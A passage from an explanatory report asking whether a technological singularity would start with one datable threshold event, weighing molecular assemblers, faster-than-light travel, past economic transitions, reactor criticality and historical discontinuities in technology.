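
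The change makes the proposal safer and perhaps more plausible, but it makes the threshold harder to find. A desktop factory could still make the parts for another factory, so the number of factories could keep doubling. But no single molecular machine would have to be a universal builder. Each generation of tools could handle a few more reactions than the last, and engineers might argue for years about which generation was the first that could build "almost anything".

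### How far laboratories have got

Researchers have made great progress on Drexler's first stage. In 1986 biochemists could not predict what shape a long natural protein would fold into. AI programs now predict most of these shapes well. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting the shapes of natural ones. But nobody has yet used designed proteins to build machines out of diamond.

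Chemists have also built a molecular robot with an arm that moves a molecule between different reactive sites on the same machine, according to the encyclopaedia article *Molecular assembler*. A commentary published with the research called the robot "A molecular assembler". The title is fair in a narrow sense because the robot controls which reaction happens, but it makes only a few small molecules and cannot make another robot.

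Work on hard materials usually relies on the scanning tunnelling microscope, whose tip can image and move single atoms. In late 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an 11-qubit quantum processor based on nine phosphorus atoms in silicon. To make such a device, researchers use the tip to remove hydrogen from chosen spots on a silicon surface, let a gas containing phosphorus react with the bare spots, and then cover the surface with more silicon. The method is very precise, but Drexler's smallest assembler would contain 20 million atoms and would also have to move.

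*Inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy for atomically precise fabrication* (2025) describes an experiment closer to Drexler's chemistry. The experimenters attached specially designed molecules to a silicon surface and moved the microscope's tip close to them. The molecules repeatedly pulled hydrogen atoms off the tip. This is the kind of mechanically controlled reaction that Smalley doubted would often work, although removing hydrogen is only one entry on his list.

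*Nanofactory*, a page by supporters of the idea, says that a working factory would require four related capabilities: building diamond by mechanical positioning, programming the positioning, running it in huge numbers of devices at once, and designing the machines. The experiments of 2025 are early work on the first two. The first known attempt to describe a complete experimental route to such a factory also appeared only in 2025.

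Running existing microscopes for longer would not achieve molecular nanotechnology. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology considers a two-kilogram microscope that places ten carbon atoms per second. Such a microscope would need about 300 million billion years to build its own weight.

The delay counts against the early forecasts, though it does not prove that assemblers are impossible. In 1986 Drexler expected the technology to sweep the world within ten to fifty years, a period that ends in 2036. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected it to provide tools against poverty and disease by the 2020s. Laboratories would now need a very sudden advance to meet either date. Smalley once remarked that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and that those who call it impossible are probably wrong. Drexler quoted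 the remark against him, but so far Drexler himself seems to have underestimated the time needed.

### What would count as the first assembler?

The day when assemblers start to produce working copies faster than they fail is a better candidate for the event than the day an assembler first copies itself. The first copying would have an exact date, but the copy might be defective, or the original might break before making another.

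Error rates determine when that happens. According to Freitas and Merkle, Drexler's smallest assembler could tolerate about one error in 100 million operations. If placing each of its 20 million atoms takes one operation, about 82% of copies would contain no errors. At one error in 10 million, only about 14% would be flawless, so if every error were fatal, each assembler would have to make more than seven copies in its lifetime to keep the population growing. At one error in a million, only about two in a billion would be flawless. A design that tolerated some faults would do better, but a fairly small improvement in accuracy could still turn a shrinking population into a growing one.

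The arrival of molecular nanotechnology would be easier to recognise than that of AGI, because investigators could weigh the product, examine copies under a microscope and count how many worked, without having to agree on what intelligence is. But the public might not find out at once. Drexler told Smalley that failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament, and a government that believed him would have good reason to keep its first success secret.

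The causal test is harder to pass. If the number of assemblers doubled every day and designers had useful products ready, the first self-copying population might well set off everything that followed. If the number doubled once a year, people would have decades to decide what to build, how to power it and whether to permit it, and those decisions would affect the outcome more than the first copy did. An AI that could remove the delays in design and engineering would make the fast scenario much more plausible, but it would probably have begun to transform research before it built an assembler.

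## Would faster-than-light travel be the event?

Faster-than-light travel has much less support than the other candidates. Writers on the singularity hardly ever propose it as the start of the transition. They usually mention it as something a superintelligence might achieve later, or that even a superintelligence could not do.

Kurzweil considers several ways around the speed of light in chapters 3 and 6 of *The Singularity Is Near*, but he calls them speculative and says that his forecast depends on none of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects much of that forecast in *The Singularity Is Far*, gives him credit for this. The speed of light matters to Kurzweil's forecast only once computers reach the limits of the solar system's matter and energy, which he expects early in the twenty-second century, more than fifty years after his date for the singularity. Further growth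 would then have to come mainly from spreading to other stars.

Others also treat interstellar travel as separate from the singularity. Yudkowsky once ranked future technologies by how much they shock people. His scale, which Nanotechnology Now summarises, puts interstellar travel at level 2, nanotechnology and human-equivalent AI at level 3, and the singularity at level 4. An article from i4is, the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, proposes uploading travellers' minds and recreating them at another star, which would make the journey possible without faster-than-light travel.

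The best-known case for a threshold comes from the film *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996), in which an inventor makes humanity's first faster-than-light flight in 2063. A passing alien ship detects the flight and lands, and human society improves enormously over the following decades. The flight has an exact date, but it sets off these changes only because the aliens are nearby and treat such flights as a reason to make contact. It is a threshold for joining an interstellar society, and it would have changed much less if no aliens had noticed it.

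### Limits on any intelligence

Two of the comments on Vinge that Hanson collected in 1998 treat light speed as a limit even on superhuman minds. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, thought that those who passed through a singularity would still face "the tough laws of the universe" and would not fly faster than light. He also expected breakdowns and power failures to hold them back. Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity*, a mailing list post, doubted that such problems would, since a superintelligence might get around them.

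But Michael Nielsen, also a physicist, agreed with Benford about the speed of light. In his comment on Vinge, he argued that faster-than-light signals would allow communication with the past. Since there was no evidence that such signals existed, he thought them very probably impossible, even for an AI that dominated the Earth. He also cited other limits, including a 1982 proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state and a computing problem that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve efficiently.

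Vinge replied to Benford that some barriers people regard as immutable might be misconceptions, but he conceded to Nielsen that some clearly stated goals are unattainable.

The speed of light would hinder a fast mind more than a slow one, giving the fast mind a good reason to stay compact. A signal takes at least 43 milliseconds to cross the Earth, which a mind running a million times faster than a person's would experience as about 12 hours. If it sent a question to the nearest star, about 4.2 light-years away, it would wait the equivalent of more than eight million years for the answer.

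Physics still leaves plenty of room for computing to grow on Earth. Kurzweil cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, given the energy its mass contains. Kurzweil thinks 10^16 operations per second is enough to match one human brain. On those figures, a one-kilogram computer could match at most about 5 × 10^34 brains, far more than any account of the singularity requires.

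### Messages into the past

Nielsen's point about the past follows from special relativity. If two events are so far apart that light could not get from one to the other in time, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which happened first. This is harmless as long as neither event can influence the other, but a faster-than-light signal would let one influence the other.

Suppose a ship is receding from Earth at 0.6c, where c is the speed of light. Each side has a transmitter whose signals travel at 4c, as measured by the sender. Earth sends a message in year 0, and it reaches the ship in year 2.5, when the ship is 10 light-years away. The ship answers at once.

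To find when the reply arrives, one has to convert from the ship's measurements (x′ and t′) to Earth's (x and t). With distances in light-years and times in years, the conversion is

x = γ(x′ + vt′) and t = γ(t′ + vx′)

where v = 0.6 and γ = 1/√(1 − v²) = 1.25. By the ship's measurements, the reply travels for T years and covers 4T light-years in Earth's direction, so x′ = −4T. By Earth's measurements, its change of position is 1.25 × (−4T + 0.6T) = −4.25T, and the time that passes is 1.25 × (T − 2.4T) = −1.75T. The reply has 10 light-years to cover, so T is about 2.35 years. The time that passes on Earth is therefore about −4.1 years, and the reply arrives about 1.6 years before Earth sent the message.

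The result depends on the ship's speed:

| Speed of the ship | When the reply reaches Earth |
|---|---|
| 0 | year 5.0 |
| 0.25c | year 2.5 |
| 0.47c | about year 0 |
| 0.6c | 1.6 years before the message |
| 0.8c | 4.4 years before the message |

In general, if signals travel at w times the speed of light, the reply reaches Earth before the message is sent whenever the ship recedes faster than 2w/(1 + w²) times the speed of light. This threshold is below 1 for every w above 1, so even signals slightly faster than light would cause the problem if the ship were fast enough. Earth could then read the reply and decide not to send the message, which is a contradiction.

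One solution is to suppose that faster-than-light signals have a fixed speed relative to one special frame of reference, whoever sends them. If that frame were Earth's, the reply would arrive in year 5. But relativity holds that the laws of physics are the same in every inertial frame, so this solution requires giving up a principle that has survived a century of tests.

The wormholes in Kurzweil's book have the same problem. A wormhole is a hypothetical tunnel connecting two distant places, so a traveller could take the short cut without outrunning light locally. In an example Kurzweil takes from the physicist Kip Thorne, a rocket carries one mouth of a wormhole to the star Vega, 25 light-years away, at 99.995% of the speed of light. The trip takes 25 years by Earth's clocks but only three months by the rocket's, and people on Earth could step through to Vega after three months. If the rocket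 then brought its mouth home at the same speed, it would arrive in year 50 having aged six months. Anyone who entered that mouth would come out of the other about 49 years earlier.

Kurzweil also suggests that engineers might change the speed of light itself. He cites an analysis of an ancient natural nuclear reactor in West Africa that seemed to show the speed had changed by 4.5 parts in 100 million, or about 13 metres per second, over two billion years. Kurzweil says the finding needs confirmation, but he hopes that a vastly greater intelligence could amplify a small effect.

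### Warp drives

Relativity forbids a ship to overtake light that is passing through the same region, but it allows space itself to stretch and shrink. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre used this freedom to describe a "warp drive", in which a bubble of space carries a ship along. In units where c = 1, distances in his spacetime follow the formula

ds² = −dt² + (dx − v·f·dt)² + dy² + dz²

where v is the speed of the bubble and f is 1 inside it and 0 far outside. A ship at the centre moves a distance dx = v·dt, so the bracket is zero and ds² = −dt². Its clock therefore agrees with clocks far away, whatever the value of v, even if v is above 1.

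The difficulty is the energy required. Einstein's equations show that Alcubierre's design needs negative energy density in the bubble's wall, where f changes. For a bubble of radius R with a thin wall of thickness d, the total energy is equivalent to a mass of about −v²R²/(12Gd), where v is now in ordinary units and G is the gravitational constant. A bubble 100 metres in radius with a one-metre wall would need about −10^30 kg to travel at the speed of light, roughly half the Sun's mass in magnitude. At 4c it would need sixteen times as much.

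This breaks the weak energy condition, which requires every observer to measure an energy density of zero or more. *The Warp Drive* (2025) explains that such conditions do not follow from general relativity. Physicists add them to exclude solutions that seem unphysical, so breaking one does not prove that a warp drive is impossible. Quantum physics allows slightly negative energies in some circumstances, but nobody knows how to collect a kilogram of negative energy, let alone half the Sun's mass.

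In 2021 Erik Lentz claimed to have found a faster-than-light drive that needed only positive energy. *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025) points out that this claim conflicts with theorems covering very general classes of warp drive, and concludes that Lentz's drive would need negative energy. It adds that even a drive without this problem might permit time travel, which many physicists suspect is impossible.

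Claims like Lentz's are difficult to assess partly because a drive's energy density can be positive for some observers and negative for others. If a material has energy density ρ and pressure p along some direction, an observer moving in that direction at speed v measures an energy density of (ρ + pv²)/(1 − v²), again with c = 1. With ρ = 1 and p = −2, an observer at rest measures 1, but one moving at 0.8c measures about −0.8. The calculation therefore has to cover all possible observers, which is the subject of *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (2026).

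Most warp drive designs that avoid negative energy do so by staying below the speed of light. Alexey Bobrick and Gianni Martire argued in 2021 that a warp drive is essentially a shell of material that coasts and needs a separate means of propulsion. They found positive-energy versions, but only below light speed. In 2024, Jared Fuchs and colleagues worked out a more detailed example, which also stays below light speed and moves at a constant velocity. It would pack more than twice the mass of Jupiter into a shell 20 metres in radius, and they did not show how to get it moving.

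The newest assessments are not encouraging either. *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* cites Ken Olum's theorem that faster-than-light travel, as he defines it, requires negative energy under one technical assumption. It also mentions Huey's recent proposal for a faster-than-light drive that satisfies the weak energy condition. But Huey's drive uses infinitely thin membranes that are not confined to a finite region, so it falls outside the main theorems and engineers could not build it. Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron add no-go results in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes* (2026).

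### Would it set off anything else?

If somebody built such a drive, the first flight would be easy to date and fairly easy to recognise. Light takes about four hours to reach Earth from Neptune. A ship could fly there, switch on a beacon and be home within the hour, and telescopes would pick up the beacon about three hours later. A small faster-than-light effect would be harder to establish. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to beat light by about 60 nanoseconds over 730 kilometres, and it took months to trace the result to faults such as a loose fibre-optic cable.

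The causal test is much harder to pass. In his 1998 replies, Vinge accepted Bostrom's point that design problems would keep nanotechnology alone from producing a singularity. This objection applies even more strongly to a starship drive. An assembler could help build computers, but a faster ship does not help anyone design a better ship or mind. A singularity on Earth would not require faster-than-light travel, since light can already travel between any two of the planet's laboratories or factories within a tenth of a second.

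Access to other stars would bring more resources, but it would not by itself make the growth rate rise. Suppose a civilisation spreads in every direction at a constant speed and its resources are proportional to the volume it occupies. The volume grows with the cube of the time t, so its growth rate is 3/t, or 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a millennium. A drive ten times as fast would give the civilisation a thousand times the volume at every date, but the same growth rate.

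Signals into the past would be a better candidate for a cause. Kurzweil describes a proposal by the physicist Todd Brun for a computer that sends its results back in time, so that even a very long calculation gives its answer almost immediately. AI researchers with such a machine could get the results of a year's experiments on the day they began, and progress might well become explosive. Kurzweil reports that Brun's scheme seems to avoid the usual paradoxes, because the answer appears only after somebody has asked the question. But Brun offered no design, and Kurzweil also leaves time travel out of his forecast.

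## Did earlier great transitions have a threshold event?

None of the proposed threshold events has clearly happened yet, so arguments about them depend on forecasts. Earlier transitions are easier to examine because their outcomes are known. The two largest are the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Historians have had plenty of time to identify a threshold event in either, if one occurred.

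### Dating the Industrial Revolution

Older accounts of the Industrial Revolution describe a sudden start in the late eighteenth century. The economist Walt Rostow dated Britain's "take-off" to the two decades after 1783. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates that seemed to support him, with income per head growing by about 1.6% a year between 1801 and 1831. But in the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley showed that such estimates gave too much weight to cotton, which grew very fast but was only a small part of the economy. Crafts's revised figure for the same years was about 0.5%.

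Slower growth also implied an earlier start. Historians know roughly how much Britain produced in the nineteenth century, so if income rose to that level more slowly, it must have started higher. For a given income in 1831, growth of 0.5% a year instead of 1.6% makes income in 1801 nearly 40% higher, and Britain must have gained that extra income before 1801.

Later researchers have looked for the start in earlier centuries but have not agreed on a date. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) finds that English productivity did not grow before 1600, grew by 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) finds no upward trend in output per person until the 1660s, followed by two accelerations, one before and one after the Industrial Revolution. *British Economic Growth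 and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) estimates that output per person grew by 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and by 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. At those rates, it would double in about 530 years and 144 years respectively.

Bouscasse and colleagues infer productivity from wages and population. If the land and the methods of work stay the same, more workers mean lower wages. Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which suggests that methods had improved. But productivity grew by only 2% a decade, so a worker would have seen an improvement of about 8% over a forty-year career.

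*Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) reviews this research and concludes that growth accelerated gradually rather than taking off. Crafts also found that industrial productivity grew faster than researchers believed in the 1980s, though more slowly than older accounts claimed.

People were leaving farm work long before the steam engine, too. Historians estimate that farming employed about 58% of English workers in 1522, 39% in 1700, 37% in 1759, 32% in 1801 and 24% in 1851, though the earlier figures are rough. About three-fifths of this fall had happened by 1759. Bouscasse and colleagues cite research that dates the start of the decline to around 1600, which is also when they estimate productivity growth began. If the share fell steadily over the seventeenth century, farming stopped employing most English workers in the early 1640s. People at the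 time would have had trouble noticing this, since England took no census until 1801.

### Watt's engine

Inventions have more exact dates, and the most famous candidate is the improved steam engine that James Watt patented in 1769. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) cites Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that without Watt's engine, Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower. At Broadberry's growth rate of 0.48% a year, the economy would have made up the difference in about eleven weeks.

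The steam engine mattered little at first because water power remained cheaper for most users, and because large parts of the economy, including farming, hardly used steam. Britain had about 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800, 160,000 in 1830, 1.7 million in 1870 and 9.65 million in 1907. Crafts calculates that steam added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1830. From 1830 to 1860, when Britain was building its railways, it added 0.24 points a year.

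Steam was still important. Von Tunzelmann's figure stops in 1800, and without steam, Britain in 1907 would surely have been much poorer. But Watt's engine cannot have started the acceleration, because growth had begun to rise more than a century before the engine appeared. The other famous inventions did not depend on it either, since inventors originally designed the new textile machines for other sources of power.

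Bouscasse and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the earlier growth, such as the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing and the expansion of trade. Most of these were long processes, and none provides an obvious day on which growth began. Even the name "Industrial Revolution" became common in English only in the 1880s, after the historian Arnold Toynbee used it in his lectures.

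The spread of farming was slower still. People in several parts of the world began to domesticate plants and animals independently, and the change from hunting and gathering lasted from about 10,000 BC to 3000 BC. Somebody must have planted the first crop, but its results took longer than a lifetime to appear.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson looked for both transitions in a single series of world output figures. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models the past two million years as a succession of "modes", each growing exponentially at its own rate. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy and has little effect on overall growth until it becomes a large part.

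His preferred model combines an old mode x with a new mode y as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where a sets how sharply one gives way to the other. When a is 1, the two simply add up. When a is larger, the new mode replaces the old one quickly, as farming did when it competed with hunting for land. When a is close to zero, the two modes depend on each other and the change is gradual. The growth rate of the whole economy is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. The first four columns below are Hanson's, and the last follows from them.

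| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | a | Time for its weight to rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 | about 2,400 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 | about 430 years |

Both transitions took less time than the economy had needed to double once under the previous growth mode. World output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, because in his model the transition to industry was still under way.

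He assumes that the next growth mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones did. The farming economy doubled about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. Similar factors would give the next mode a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, which is the basis of the two-week figure in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) expects a doubling time of days. He thinks the change is likely within a century, but his methods for dating it give years ranging from 1976 to 2120.

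Even a transition this large would be hard to notice at first. Hanson gives the example of a new growth mode that combines with industry as gradually as industry combined with farming. In 2041 it raises the growth rate by 6%, for example from 5% a year to 5.3%. Statisticians might well dismiss that as noise. But by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before 2040.

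The evidence for all this is thin. Hanson took most of his output figures from the economist Brad DeLong, who had estimated them from population figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the method behind such population figures as "educated guess-work". For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson has only two estimates: 10,000 people in about 2 million BC and half a million in about 750,000 BC. Those two numbers imply a doubling time of about 221,000 years, so his hunting mode is based almost entirely on two guesses.

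Three modes also provide only two transitions, and even their dates depend on the model. When Hanson added the modes together, he needed a fourth mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, and industry became dominant in 1903. This model's average error was 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the model that gives 2020, so two almost equally good fits can produce dates more than a century apart.

The record may not contain separate growth modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits world output since 10,000 BC with a version of the hyperbolic equation that allows for random shocks. He estimates the feedback strength b at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. On his chart, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as gentle waves around a single line.

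Roodman's fit gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, which he does not take literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, and the world has a little over eight billion people.

Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than exponentially, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that this pattern fits the data better than exponential growth across countries and periods. The number of past transitions economists find therefore depends partly on the growth curve they expect.

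### A singularity in the past

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a post on his website Bactra, that the singularity has already happened. He identifies it with the Industrial Revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and says it was over by the end of 1918. He presents this as a half-crank pet notion, but the argument is worth taking seriously.

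Shalizi finds all the signs that people usually expect of a singularity in that period. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, old limits of space and time disappeared, and people's lives became bound up with machines. Markets and modern bureaucracies served as the vast, inhuman systems for processing information. He does not consider them intelligent, but he thinks they calculate without pause and tend to absorb more and more of the world.

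His conclusion depends on what "singularity" means. The nineteenth century ended familiar ways of life, so it fits von Neumann's remark fairly well. But it produced no superhuman mind, which Vinge required, and growth of 0.48% a year is far from vertical. If Shalizi is right, there has been one completed singularity, and he dates its end but not its beginning. Even the end date is debatable, since DeLong, who takes up Shalizi's argument, divides the history since 1750 into a period up to 1870 that opened up new possibilities and a period from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns of modern life.

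### A threshold in a pile of graphite

Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, is a good example of a gradual build-up with an exact threshold. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built it from graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago, and on 2 December 1942 it produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.99, a million fissions cause 990,000 more, which cause 980,100 more, and the chain dies out. If k is 1, each fission causes one more on average, so the reaction sustains itself, a state called criticality. If k is above 1, the number of fissions grows with every generation.

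Each new layer of the pile slightly raised k, the average number of new fissions each fission caused, because a smaller fraction of the neutrons escaped through the surface of a larger pile. k rose as smoothly around 1 as anywhere else. The chain reaction's behavior changed sharply there because n generations multiply the number of fissions per generation by k^n, which shrinks toward zero if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

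| k | Fissions after 1,000 generations, starting from 1 million | Steady activity, as a multiple of the neutron source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 43 | 100 |
| 0.999 | about 368,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 million | no steady level |
| 1.001 | about 2.7 million | no steady level |
| 1.01 | about 21 billion | no steady level |

The last column matters because uranium constantly releases a few neutrons spontaneously. Below criticality, each of these starts a chain that eventually ends, and the activity settles at 1/(1 − k) times the source. Fermi's team could therefore anticipate the threshold by plotting, as the pile grew, a quantity that would fall to zero at criticality, and they knew roughly how many layers they would need. Cadmium rods, which absorb neutrons, kept the finished pile below the threshold until Fermi had the last one pulled out.

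There was no explosion, because k was only about 1.0006 and the activity took about two minutes to double. It would have doubled in about a second if all the neutrons had appeared immediately, but a small fraction emerge seconds later, from the decay of fission products. The reaction can run away violently only above a second threshold, a k of about 1.0065 for uranium-235, where it grows even without these late neutrons.

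Criticality passes all three tests as the start of the chain reaction. It is a weaker candidate for the start of the nuclear age, because physicists had discovered fission four years earlier and others would probably have built a reactor before long. The public did not hear of the pile until 1945. Like k, the feedback parameter r marks a change in the type of growth at 1. But Fermi could track k with a neutron counter, and nobody has a comparable instrument for r.

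### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for abrupt progress to find out how common it is (*Discontinuous progress investigation*, 2015, updated 2020). Researchers began with inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, which they found through their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, some in response to a bounty. For each invention they chose measures with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day.

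They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, so the machine arrived 95 years early.

In 38 trends, the researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of at least a century. Many of these were in patchy data, where the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events caused jumps of a century or more that clearly broke with the past:

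| Year | Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
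| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
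| 1987 | The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these jumps came from thresholds that the records did not measure. Nuclear weapons, for instance, need a critical mass. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the 1919 flight similarly. Aircraft had been gradually improving in speed and range, but their speed could not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The first to do so averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks someone watching the trends in rockets and aircraft could have predicted the 1957 jump.

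The size of a jump also depends on what people expected. Warships had been growing along a roughly hyperbolic curve, and to anyone who had extended that curve, the *Great Eastern* would have been only 11 to 13 years early, instead of about 400.

A record can jump without much else changing. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for a message of more than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. The *Great Eastern*, a ship of record size, never filled its holds. After the early pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

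Important inventions often caused no clear jump. AI Impacts found none in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived. The printing press mainly changed the growth rate of book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. Grace noticed that sharp changes of rate and jumps tend to occur together. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change of rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she warns that this was a quick observation.

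Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, clear jump, and these jumps averaged about one per trend every thousand years. At that rate, a trend has about a 3% chance of such a jump in any 30-year period. AI Impacts treats its rates as a loose upper bound for similar trends, because its researchers picked cases that looked abrupt. They may also have missed some jumps, since several of their data series are short. Of their two AI trends, image recognition and chess, neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress, but two trends are too few to estimate a separate rate for AI.

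The rate also applies to narrow measurements, and none of the trends measured the output of a whole economy. The 16 trends in features of products, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. At the average rate, someone who followed 100 independent trends for 30 years could expect about three to jump by a century or more, whether or not a wider transition was under way.

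## Why do some hold that no single threshold exists?

Several writers think there would be no single day on which a singularity began. Historians have not found such a day for the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because their records are poor or because there was none. Those who hold this view about a singularity argue from the shape of growth curves, how people choose what to measure, and the slow pace of the world a superintelligence would have to work in. Some of these arguments are weaker than they first seem.

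### The bend in the curve

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the best-known argument against a single threshold in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 post on his blog, The Technium. The apparent "knee" of an exponential curve moves with the end of the chart, so anyone who takes the steep part for a singularity will always find one close to the present.

Suppose something doubles every ten years. Three people chart it, one in 2000, one in 2030 and one in 2050, and each chooses a scale that puts the latest value at the top of the page. The table gives the height of the curve in each year as a share of the page's height.

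| Year | Chart made in 2000 | Chart made in 2030 | Chart made in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1980 | 25% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| 2000 | 100% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 2030 | – | 100% | 25% |
| 2050 | – | – | 100% |

Kelly called the singularity a "phantom" that appears whenever people look back on exponential growth. On the chart that ends in 2000, that year is at the top of a steep rise. On the chart that ends in 2050, the year 2000 is on what looks like flat ground. If takeoff is the point where the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height, it comes about 33 years before the end of each chart. The charts ending in 2000, 2030 and 2050 therefore put takeoff in 1967, 1997 and 2017, respectively.

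Kurzweil (2006) replied the same year in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreeing that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity "is not a discrete event". He said he had never meant a singularity in the mathematical sense. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, defines that sense as a growth rate that goes to infinity. Kurzweil argued, though, that the same growth can matter far more at one level than at another. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, also in three doublings, and changed the world.

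When Kelly republished the essay on Substack, a reader raised the related objection that phase transitions do not depend on how fast anything changes. Water, for example, can cool at a steady rate and still freeze at a particular temperature. A commenter who appears to be Kelly agreed, admitted conflating the two ideas, and said that a phase transition could come "any day now". Kelly's original argument therefore shows only that the growth curve contains no threshold, and there could still be one in what the growing quantity makes possible.

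The argument also fails for growth that is not exponential. In the hyperbolic example from the start of this report, the level becomes infinite in year 50. For an observer in year 30, the last doubling took 20 years. In year 40 the last doubling took 10 years, and in year 49 it took one. Each observer can add the length of the last doubling to the current date and get year 50, so the date does not move with the observer as Kelly's phantom does.

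Kelly's most striking example was a chart from Kurzweil's book that plots the gaps between major events in history against how long ago they happened. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended its straight line by about 30 years, to 2006, and the singularity seemed to be happening right then. Kelly thought Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result in 1800. Kurzweil objected that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis. He was right, because such an axis counts back from a date the chart's maker chooses, and the gaps will seem to shrink to nothing at that date. For the same reason, nobody can use the chart to date a singularity.

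The physicist Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every natural process that seems exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve, which levels off. In his account, the knee could be roughly the point where the S-curve starts to fall behind the exponential, with only about tenfold growth still to come. For example, if the ceiling is 1,000, an S-curve that has reached 100 is about 10% below the exponential it had been following. The knee would then mark the start of a slowdown.

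### The indicator about to peak

Alexander Chislenko, who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, no longer believed in a single event after which progress would speed up without limit. He thought people were misled by their choice of what to measure. They first worried about population, which grew hyperbolically for a time. When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed, they turned to expansion into space. By 1998 they were watching computer memory and speed.

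Chislenko argued that people pay most attention to whichever trend is about to peak, because it is the most exciting at the time, and all of history then looks like preparation for it. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

He expected people to lose interest in memory and speed as well, and they largely have. Disputes in 2026 are mostly about benchmark scores and how much research AI can do. The loss of interest in earlier indicators is a good reason to be suspicious of the current ones too.

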